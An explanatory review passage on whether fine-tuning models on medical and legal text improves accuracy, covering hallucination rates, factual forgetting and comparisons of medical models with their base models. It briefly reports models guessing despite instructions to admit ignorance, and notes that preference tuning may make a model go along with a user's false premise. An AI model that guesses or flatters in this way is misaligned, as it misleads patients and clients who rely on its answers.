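Volume and page numbers follow no pattern, and a minor district court ruling may appear only once or twice in the training text. A model that has no information about where a case was published can't tell true citations from false ones, so it would misclassify about half of them, which puts the limit near 100%. This fits the high error rates that Dahl and colleagues found for lower courts, and perhaps also the Japanese gap between precedents and statutes.

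Still, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and asking it to supply the missing piece. They then tested recall with four ordinary questions, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they couldn't recall 25–33% of them.

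That standard for recall was strict, since a model had to get each of the four questions right more than half the time. The failures were concentrated among obscure facts. The models had stored these nearly as often as popular facts, with a gap of only a few percentage points, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. A model might have the same problem with law, completing a passage of the California Civil Code with "21 days" but telling a tenant "30 days".

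Calderon and colleagues didn't test law or medicine, and they chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to train on it. The share of facts missing from a model is probably higher for district court rulings. Where the problem is recall, they expect more from longer reasoning and from later training that helps a model use the facts it has already stored, so training on more case law isn't the obvious fix.

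Medical omissions look even less like gaps in knowledge. Wu and colleagues note that language models had already reached the ceiling of traditional tests of medical knowledge. The general models' scores improved when a prompt encouraged complete recommendations, so the models must have already contained some of the information they had been leaving out. Gringras found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus did some harm by leaving information out but almost none through what they said. In the alprazolam case, Claude gave a psychiatrist the schedule that it withheld from the patient.

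These results support the part of the first premise about habits. Fine-tuning can change habits with relatively few examples, but a good prompt can change them too. In the Japanese study, law professors complained about the format of 10 of the 36 answers they commented on when the models saw only the question, and 2 of 32 when the prompt included sample answers. When Choi and colleagues also supplied the relevant statutes, complaints about missing or wrong statutes fell from 11 of 32 answers to 6 of 36. Complaints that an answer applied the law poorly to the facts hardly changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. The numbers are small, but they suggest that applying the law to the facts is harder to improve than knowledge or format.

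False assumptions in a question cause another kind of error. Stanford HAI gives the example "Why did Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" She joined the majority, but a model may have learned this and still invent reasons for a dissent. GPT-3.5 often gave plausible answers to such questions, while Llama 2 rejected more false premises but sometimes denied that real cases or justices existed.

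Patients may ask questions that rest on a mistaken assumption. Someone on warfarin might ask how many hours to leave between it and ibuprofen, wrongly assuming that spacing the doses makes the combination safe. A model trained on pharmacology texts could still answer without correcting the assumption, especially if preference tuning has rewarded it for agreeing with people. Fine-tuning could help if the training examples include such questions, with answers that correct the mistake. Training on exam questions might instead teach the model to accept a question's premises, because those in exams are nearly always true.

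Guessing is the easiest of the four causes to measure. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a closed-book test of 6,000 expert-level questions in six fields, including law and health. One of their sample questions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas case. They told the models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, and scored them accordingly:

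net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The paper also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It usually guessed when it didn't have the right answer, despite the instruction.

Newer models are more accurate, and some guess much less. In the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model. It got 68% right and had a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, a penalty that might suit medicine, Claude would score about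 2 and Gemini about 45. These totals pool all six fields, so they don't give a model's error rate in law or health alone. But they show that a developer can greatly reduce guessing in a general model, and that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the safest to consult.

Models also differ in how readily they guess when giving medical references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a study of answers about a common skin condition, found that ChatGPT-5.2 consistently gave references, but between 18.2% and 50.0% of them were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids inventing sources but leaves a doctor with nothing to check.

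The evidence therefore supports the first premise only in part. General models do make errors in both fields, and a lack of knowledge is a good explanation for their errors on obscure case law. But missing warnings, false assumptions and guesses come more from how a model uses what it knows, so adding textbooks to its training data doesn't address their main cause.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

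Privacy is a common reason for wanting to fine-tune a model even if a general one gives equally accurate answers, though strictly it is a reason to host a model locally. A hospital may want patient records to stay on its own computers, and a law firm owes its clients confidentiality. Either can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines without fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning on the records also creates a new risk, because models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them.

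Fine-tuning becomes more attractive when the hospital's hardware can run only a small model, because learning when to decline may be a more realistic goal for such a model than learning all of medicine. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not reliably hallucinate less. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a cheaper commercial model, got only 16% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

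A small tuned model can also be cheaper if it does the same narrow job thousands of times a day, such as sorting referral letters. The savings have to cover the cost of preparing examples and testing the tuned model, and much of that work has to be repeated whenever a better base model appears.

The case for fine-tuning is stronger for smaller languages and jurisdictions, although the motive there is partly accuracy. Developers of general models have less text from these places to train on, and evaluators pay them less attention. The questions in Jackson and colleagues' test are all in English, and many of the sources come from the US and the UK. The shortage of text also limits fine-tuning. Even the SaulLM developers, who set out to collect English-language law, gathered far less UK legislation than US government legal text. Developers would find even less text for a country with fewer published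 judgments.

Some firms want a model that writes the way they do. Dahl and colleagues say firms might tune a model on their internal research memos and style guides, and they name the legal technology company Harvey as a business built on such tuning at the time. A few examples in the prompt may be enough to fix the format, as the Japanese exam answers suggest. But tuning removes the need to include them in every request, and it can use far more examples than a prompt can hold.

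Another reason to fine-tune is control over updates. The default model in the free version of ChatGPT changed repeatedly, so people who used it for legal drafting went through eight models in about two years. The rate of invented citations fell and then rose, though the users had changed nothing. A firm that holds its own model's weights decides when the model changes and can test the new version first, but it must also keep the model current as the law changes.

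## How teaching a model new facts can produce false answers

If a model makes errors about rarely cited cases because it never learned them, the obvious remedy is to train it on them. This works only if the training supplies the missing facts and introduces no new faults, which are the second and third premises of the case for fine-tuning. Experiments since 2024 suggest that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, though slowly, and that the usual method makes the model lose some of the facts it had learned. This loss is called factual forgetting, and it means that the fine-tuned model gives a wrong answer to a question it used to answer correctly.

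### Sorting facts by what a model already knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They first tested what their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, knew before fine-tuning. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four random worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 more generated with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

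| Category | How the model answered | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer right with some prompts | The capital of Toledo District | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer never right, but a random one sometimes was | What Scott McGrew does for a living | 17% |
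| Unknown | No answer right | Where Benedict is | 36% |

Even after fine-tuning, the models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so they probably had not stored most of these facts. A model could still have stored a fact and failed 170 times.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, for up to 50 passes through the data. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. It picked up the known training examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. A linear formula fitted the results well:

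test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. With that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% after 50 passes. These figures are low because the test included facts the model had never known. The worst case was a training set made up entirely of unknown facts, where accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

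Stopping training early avoids most of this damage, but only because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. It therefore suits a developer who wants to teach the model a format, but not a hospital that wants it to learn this year's guidelines.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown training examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and longer training did not lower that accuracy. Over all the questions, about 36% were answered right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for ordinary training stopped at its best point. For medical advice, it would be worth losing some right answers to avoid that many wrong ones, though the model learns no new medicine this way.

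The most useful training examples were facts the model half knew. Training on these MaybeKnown facts brought accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% for training on HighlyKnown facts. This supports a modest version of the second premise, in which fine-tuning can make a model better at recalling facts it has already stored. Calderon and colleagues found that models commonly fail to recall obscure facts they have stored.

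### Losing old facts while learning new ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) isolated the loss more cleanly. They used only facts at the two extremes, HighlyKnown and Unknown. Their main model was a small version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a work is in. Throughout training, they tested it on a separate set of known facts held out of the training data.

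In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points, levelling off only when the model had finished learning. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated the training without the unknown facts, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed high, at about 96%, so the new facts caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself.

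Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, lost 11 to 12 points of accuracy. They lost more on facts they had recalled only some of the time, where Llama's accuracy fell from about 63% to 45% and Qwen's from about 68% to 49%. If the same pattern holds in medicine and law, accuracy would fall most on facts that a model recalls inconsistently, such as uncommon drug interactions and minor rulings. Those are also the facts a developer is most likely to want to strengthen.

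### Guessing, capacity or interference

There are three main explanations for the loss. The first is learned guessing. Because supervised fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, the model may learn to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact. The second is limited capacity, meaning that a model can store only so many facts and new ones displace old ones. The third is interference. If a model represents similar names in similar ways, a change made for one name also alters the answers for similar names.

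Gekhman and colleagues favoured the explanation that the model learns to guess, because accuracy also fell on unrelated questions. For example, training on new facts about where places are could lower accuracy on questions about who founded a company.

Kaplan and colleagues designed a test to distinguish between the explanations. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. In one version, they built the names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question and the training method were the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both versions. If the model was learning to guess or running out of capacity, the two versions should have done similar damage.

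With a million new facts, accuracy on the held-out real places fell by 39 points when the facts used name-like names and by about 4 when they used identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with random characters. Before any fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal representations of each kind with those of real city names, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

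| Names of the 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One piece random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

They explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links each name to an answer. In simplified form, learning one new fact has this effect on an old one:

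change in an answer's score for the old name = push on that answer from the new fact × similarity of the two names

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan too. The model starts to answer that Milan is in Greece when such increases together exceed the lead "Italy" had.

This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the main cause, because storing a million identifiers also takes capacity. It is weaker evidence against learned guessing, because a model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name and treat the identifiers as a different sort of question. Interference between similar names also doesn't obviously explain why a model gets worse at answering questions about founders after training on locations. Kaplan and colleagues call interference a main driver of the loss and accept that more than one explanation can be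 true.

Shared wording may help explain the spread between topics, since short factual questions tend to be worded similarly whatever they are about. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on reasoning questions about unknown facts, then tested them on variants of those questions. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on variants with similar wording but by only 6 to 7 points on variants with different wording, and whether the meaning was the same made little difference.

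### When false answers appear, and whether the old facts are gone

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch only on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. After a plateau, they began to learn which person had attended which university. At the same point, they began to make confident wrong predictions about people they had never seen, which the researchers call hallucination. The models were less confident about these people than about those in their training data, so lower confidence gave some indication that a prediction might be wrong.

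Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biographies of new people. Performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data, a method called replay, helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

After a collapse of this kind, the facts may still be in the model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned the small open model OLMo 2 1B on invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages. The model's recall of old facts collapsed, came back as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. The old facts never appeared in the training, so the ones that came back must have survived in the weights.

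Palit and colleagues attribute this to two processes. Early training shifts the model's representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers, which hides the old answers. Training also makes small changes to the representations of individual facts, and these accumulate into a lasting loss. To test this, they removed the largest component of the total change to each weight matrix. The model could then recall most of the hidden facts, but its recall of the new ones got somewhat worse. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

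The model did not recover the old facts on its own when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's name is a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the shared shift stays useful for the new facts and training never reverses it. Medicine may be more like this case than the one with invented people, since a drug's name often indicates its class. But Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model, and their two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

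Researchers also disagree about which part of the model the damage affects. These language models contain attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which transform it at each word and hold much of the factual knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and they attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers. Dang and colleagues found that after training on new facts, the attention layers gave less weight to the person's name in the question, and that penalizing changes to these layers' output reduced the errors. The findings may differ because one study trained tiny models from scratch and the other used ordinary pretrained ones.

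### An example with drug names

None of these experiments tested drug names, so the following example is an inference from their results. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on facts about velixaban, a fictional new blood thinner that patients take once a day. The model already answers correctly that patients with atrial fibrillation usually take apixaban, a real drug of the same class, twice a day.

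In an example with invented figures, the model's score for "twice" on apixaban is 0.6 higher than its score for "once", and training on velixaban pushes "once" up by 1.0 relative to "twice". If the similarity of the two names is 0.7, the push on apixaban's answer is 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7. This exceeds the 0.6 lead, so the answer changes to "once a day", which would halve the patient's daily dose. If the training text had used a laboratory code for the new drug, with a similarity of 0.45, the push would have been 0.45 and the answer would have stayed right.

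To discover this error, the hospital would have to retest the model on the drugs it already knew, starting with those with similar names, because testing it on velixaban would not reveal the error.

Case names carry a similar risk, since thousands of them begin with "United States v." and many others pair common surnames. Citations such as "995 F.2d 348" look like random identifiers, but a general model has already seen many in the same format, and new ones could interfere with those. The identifiers in the experiment did little harm because they bore little resemblance to anything the model knew.

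### Protecting the old facts

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The simpler one is to train only the attention layers and freeze the rest. Their 1.5-billion-weight model, trained this way, still learned the question format and kept 93.1% accuracy on the held-out facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. This could suit a law firm that wants answers in its house style but doesn't want to teach the model new law. In the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, training all the attention weights no longer protected the old facts, so the researchers had to restrict training to one of the four kinds of attention matrix.

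The other remedy, self-distillation, allows the model to learn new facts but penalises it for changing its predictions more than necessary:

loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

distillation loss = τ² × average over tokens of Σ P(teacher) × log [P(teacher) ÷ P(student)]

- **The task loss** is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning.
- **The student** is the model in training. **The teacher** is a frozen copy of it, saved after one pass through the known facts, when it has learned the format but none of the new facts.
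- **The sum** runs over every token that could come next. It is zero if teacher and student give identical probabilities, and it grows as they diverge.
- **λ** sets the weight of this penalty against the task loss. Kaplan and colleagues used 1. Higher values protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.
- **τ**, the temperature, adjusts both sets of probabilities before the comparison. At 0.5, the value they chose, it exaggerates the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, so the penalty mostly concerns the teacher's leading candidates. The factor τ² keeps the strength of the penalty comparable across temperatures.

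With this loss, accuracy on the held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

| What Kaplan and colleagues trained | New facts learned | Held-out old facts right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | None taught | 95.8% |
| All weights, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
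| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, at the better of two ranks | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

LoRA prevented only about a third of the loss. Penalties on the size of the weight changes did no better than LoRA. They treat all weight changes alike, whereas self-distillation acts on the model's predictions. Self-distillation worked about as well when it compared predictions for only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens as when it used the whole vocabulary, but using 76 random tokens gave no protection.

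Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set in which facts appear only incidentally. Compared with the highest accuracy reached in any of the three runs, final accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points lower with standard training, 1.7 points lower with self-distillation and 0.9 points lower with attention-only training. Measuring from that peak makes the loss from standard training look larger, since that model ended only 2.6 points below where it began, a difference of about six answers on a test of 229 questions. An AI judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers about as often as the standard model's.

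Dang and colleagues propose KnownPatch, a less resource-intensive method that saves some known facts for the end of training. They trained a model first on unknown facts about invented people and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy was lower when the same data came in random order, so the timing mattered. Even a 5% share of known facts helped. Adding known facts at the end also protected accuracy on kinds of fact that weren't among them, which suggests that the method does more than remind the model of particular answers. However, the models were trained for only three passes through the data by default, probably too few to learn most of the new facts.

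When Dang and colleagues made every training example of one kind unknown to the model, such as every person's university, accuracy on old facts of that kind fell by more than half. It fell less when the training data kept some known examples of the same kind. A developer who teaches a model about new drugs should therefore probably include drugs it already knows in the same training data.

### Adding facts one after another

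Medicine and law change constantly, so a model that holds its knowledge in its weights needs repeated updates. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, simulated this by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. They tested whether the model could use each fact as well as repeat it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

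When training repeated each fact in two fixed forms, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after the last update. When training used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. A follow-up experiment showed that the difference came from how the model was taught the later facts. After ten further updates, accuracy on an earlier fact was 44–48% if the later training used varied examples and 8–9% if it used repeated statements, regardless of how the model had learned the earlier fact.

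Even in the better result, the model failed more than half the questions after twenty updates. Putting the fact in the prompt, which is roughly what retrieval does, gave 91% accuracy under somewhat more lenient marking. As in the work of Palit and colleagues, the model kept traces of the facts it had forgotten. When the model that was trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in the probability of the original statement. These traces may help researchers recover the fact, but a patient who asks about it still gets a wrong answer.

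### How far the results apply to medicine and law

Most of these experiments used small models, ranging from 44 million weights (Zucchet and colleagues) to 8 billion, though Dang and colleagues checked their key findings on a model with 32 billion. None tested a frontier model. The questions mostly had one short answer, and the new facts were often invented or unrelated to one another. A clinical guideline, by contrast, explains its recommendations and relates them to things the model already knows, which could make it easier to learn or create more overlap with old facts. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens, with general text mixed in, also differs from many passes over a few thousand questions.

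The most direct medical test found that fine-tuning helped, but not mainly by supplying correct new text. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers trained three models, each with about 7 billion weights, to explain 500 medical terms and tested them on 100 others. Some versions learned from Wikipedia articles. Others learned from the model's own explanations, after a small classifier had used the model's internal state to identify and remove claims that were probably false. The researchers had trained the classifier on separate terms, with Wikipedia as the reference.

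| Share of claims supported by Wikipedia | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.6% | 43.6% | 33.2% |
| Trained on Wikipedia text | 56.8% | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| Trained on its own filtered claims | 68.8% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

All three models did best when trained on their own filtered claims, although that material was less accurate than Wikipedia. This fits the finding that familiar facts make better training examples than unfamiliar ones. Part of the improvement over the untrained models came from making fewer claims. After training on Wikipedia text, Mistral's answers shrank from an average of 66 claims to 9, and it declined about a tenth of the requests. Length is less likely to explain the difference between the two kinds of training, because the researchers matched the amount of material in the training examples. An automatic checker compared each claim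 with a single Wikipedia article, so it would have marked some true claims as unsupported. The test covered definitions of terms, but a model can define warfarin correctly and still miss its interaction with ibuprofen.

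## Whether medical fine-tuning makes answers more accurate

The second premise of the case for fine-tuning is that fine-tuning adds what a general model lacks. Researchers have tested this in medicine by comparing how fine-tuned models and the models they were built from answer the same questions. The results depend heavily on how the researchers made the comparison and on what the original model could already do.

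### How developers build medical models

Meditron, from 2023, is an example of the older approach. Its developers continued pretraining the raw Llama 2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, on PubMed articles and clinical guidelines. For some exam tests, they then trained Meditron further on sample questions from the same exam. Jeong and colleagues object to one of the resulting comparisons, with another medical model called Clinical Camel. Meditron had been trained on questions from MedMCQA, a bank of Indian medical entrance questions, while Clinical Camel answered them without that training, so any lead Meditron had could have come from the sample questions rather than the medical texts.

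Google's MedGemma family is more recent. It starts from Gemma 3, a family of general open-weight models. The first release had a version with 4 billion weights (4B), which reads text and images, and one with 27 billion (27B), which reads only text. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages of training:

1. **Image training.** Google tuned the component that turns images into numbers on more than 33 million medical images with captions or reports, most of them small patches of pathology slides.
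2. **Continued pretraining.** The model trained on Gemma 3's original mixture of data, with medical images making up 10%. Google added no medical text at this stage, because the original mixture was already large and varied.
3. **Post-training.** The model learned from a larger model's answers to medical questions, a process called distillation, and then from reinforcement learning.

The 27B text model went through only the third stage. Distillation works like the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts, except that the teacher is a larger model rather than an earlier copy of the student. For each position in an answer, Google compared the two models on 256 tokens sampled according to the teacher's probabilities.

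About 198,500 questions came from seven existing sets, with more than 90% from MedMCQA. The teacher model also generated 200,000 new questions, using five existing ones as examples each time. Most of the medical text that MedGemma learned from was therefore exam questions with a larger model's answers, whereas Meditron learned from journals and guidelines.

Google reported these accuracies for MedGemma and its base models:

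| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam style) | 50.7% | 64.4% | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| MedMCQA | 45.4% | 55.7% | 62.6% | 74.2% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 68.4% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 11.6% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 25.7% |

MedGemma beat its base model on all four tests. The first three come with practice questions, which Google used in training, so MedGemma had seen many questions of the same kind. Google used nothing from MedXpertQA, so the 27B model's 10-point gain there is the best evidence in the table that the training taught something general. But part of that gain may come from "test-time scaling", or extra computation while answering, which Google lists for the 27B MedGemma's exam scores but not for Gemma 3's. The smaller model got worse at college biology, where its accuracy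 fell from 77.8% to 70.8%.

### What a fair comparison requires

To find out what medical training adds, researchers have to compare a specialised model with its own base model. If MedGemma beat another company's model of the same size, that could be because its base model, Gemma 3, was better to begin with. Jeong and colleagues reviewed how the developers of nine medical models or model families had tested them. Six had compared theirs with the base model, two had partly allowed for the effect of the prompt, and none had tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

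Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's accuracy, and the best prompt for one model may be a poor one for another. Jeong and colleagues looked for the best prompts for Clinical Camel and its base model, Llama 2 70B, on a test of clinical knowledge. The two prompts had the same instruction and differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". When both models used prompts chosen for Clinical Camel, it beat Llama 2 on 54.5% of the exam-type tests and lost on none. When each model used its own best prompt, Clinical Camel won on none and lost on 36.4%.

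Google's comparison of MedGemma with general models is only partly fair in its use of prompts. Google gave the general models a short role, such as "You are a helpful medical assistant", because this sometimes raised their scores. But according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), it tuned MedGemma's prompts by hand, using practice questions from the tests.

Chance matters because many medical tests are short. Google's test on African medical questions had 25 multiple-choice items, and MedGemma 4B scored 52% to Gemma 3's 48%, a difference of one question. To allow for this, Jeong and colleagues drew questions at random from a test, with repeats allowed, until they had a new test of the same length. They then calculated:

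difference = accuracy of medical model − accuracy of base model

They did this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the differences. They counted a win for the medical model if the whole range was above zero, a loss if it was all below zero, and a tie otherwise.

These precautions reverse the overall result. Medical models seemed to win 74.2% of the exam-type comparisons without worked examples in the prompt when prompts were chosen only for the medical model and no allowance was made for chance. With both precautions, they won 9.0%.

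### Ten medical models against their base models

Jeong and colleagues tested ten medical language models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, on 22 text datasets. Some datasets contained exam-type questions about medical knowledge. Eight contained questions about clinical notes, such as whether a patient has asthma or what an abbreviation stands for. Hospitals would use models on notes like these, but the models' developers had not tested them on such questions. For each model and dataset, the researchers tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the best one.

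| Questions and method | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-type, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam-type, three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam-type, after training on each test | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
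| Clinical notes, after training on each test | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The fourth row has the most striking result but the least data. Most notes were too long to fit into a prompt alongside three examples, which left three datasets and 30 comparisons. The medical models won 8 of these, tied 5 and lost 17. The exam-type rows without further training cover 89 comparisons each. They include only seven models because the three Med42 models had already trained on the exam questions. Even if medical training had no effect, about two of the 89 comparisons would have counted as wins by chance.

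Some of the losses came from the form of the answer rather than its content. A model's reply had to match one of the options exactly, so a model that repeated the whole list or wandered off the subject got no credit. When Jeong and colleagues forced each model to choose a letter, the medical models' losses on exam-type questions without worked examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. BioMedGPT went from losing every clinical-note comparison without examples to winning half of them. Losses on clinical notes with three examples fell from 56.7% to 43.3%. So medical training often damaged a model's ability to give a usable answer more than it damaged its medical knowledge. But fixing the format did not reveal large gains, as three of the four overall win rates rose by only about 7 or 8 points and the other fell slightly.

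A few models did much better than the rest. Clinical Camel and the first 70-billion-weight Med42 won 87.5% and 75% of their clinical-note comparisons without worked examples and lost none. Both were built from the raw Llama 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and were trained partly on conversations or question-and-answer material. Much of their advantage probably came from learning to answer at all. When the prompt included three examples to show Llama 2 what an answer looks like, Clinical Camel no longer won on any of the three remaining note datasets. Med42 still won on two of them, so it seems to have learned more than the answer format.

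The last two rows of the table show instead whether a medical model is a better starting point for further training. Jeong and colleagues used LoRA to train both models in each pair on practice questions from each test. The medical models then won just over half of the exam-type comparisons and lost none, though their average lead was only 1.6 percentage points. The change was clearest for the two versions of Meditron. Under the main scoring method, neither had won any exam-type comparisons before this training, and each won three out of four afterwards. Training on medical text had evidently changed the weights in a useful way, but the models needed practice questions to benefit from it on the tests.

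On clinical notes, both models in each pair did well after the same training, and in nearly every pair they did equally well. A hospital with a few thousand labelled notes of its own would probably gain far more from training a model on them than from starting with a medical model instead of a general one.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that medical training adds little because the base models have probably read much of the same material already. Public collections of text for training general models often include PubMed. However, their study is limited to questions with fixed answers, and its newest base model is Llama 3, from 2024. They point out that medical models might do better in a similar comparison on open-ended work, such as writing discharge instructions.

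### Contamination and unfamiliar cases

Many exam questions have been online for years, often with their answers, so the web text that developers train models on can include them. This is called contamination, and it lets a model recall correct answers it couldn't have worked out. Its score then overstates how well it would do with a new patient. Contamination from the original pretraining helps both a medical model and its base, but questions that enter during the medical training help only the medical model. Outsiders often can't check for those questions. OpenBioLLM, for example, is a family of medical models made from Llama 3, and its developers haven't disclosed what they trained it on.

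Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, tried to avoid this problem by testing models on recently published cases that the medical models had probably not seen. They used 140 multiple-choice case challenges from the medical journal *JAMA* and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They expected the medical models to do better than the generalist ones.

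| Medical model and general model | *JAMA* cases: medical / general | NEJM cases: medical / general |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama 3 70B Instruct | 66.4% / 65.0% | 74.1% / 74.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct | 17.9% / 57.1% | 30.0% / 64.3% |
| Med42-70B and Llama 2 70B Chat | 52.9% / 45.7% | 56.5% / 43.5% |
| Clinical Camel 70B and Llama 2 70B Chat | 49.3% / 45.7% | 38.9% / 43.5% |
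| JSL-MedMNX-7B and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 53.6% / 52.1% | 46.7% / 46.4% |
| BioMistral-7B and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 27.9% / 52.1% | 37.2% / 46.4% |

Two of the small medical models did far worse than their general counterparts. Three of the other four pairs were close, and in the fourth, Med42 led by 13 points on the *NEJM* cases. Its 7-point lead on the *JAMA* cases could be chance, because each score has a margin of error of about 8 points with only 140 cases.

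The large drop in OpenBioLLM-8B's performance is weaker evidence against medical training than it appears, because the comparison was uneven. According to Jeong and colleagues, its developers started from the raw Llama 3 8B, while Dorfner and colleagues compared it with the version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. Part of the gap therefore comes from Meta's tuning. BioMistral was also built from an earlier version of Mistral than the one in the table. The 70-billion-weight OpenBioLLM did start from the general model it was compared with, and those two performed equally well. Dorfner and colleagues also used the same settings for every model and did not look for each one's best prompt. The results are still useful to a hospital that can download either model, because they show that the general one does better, whatever the reason.

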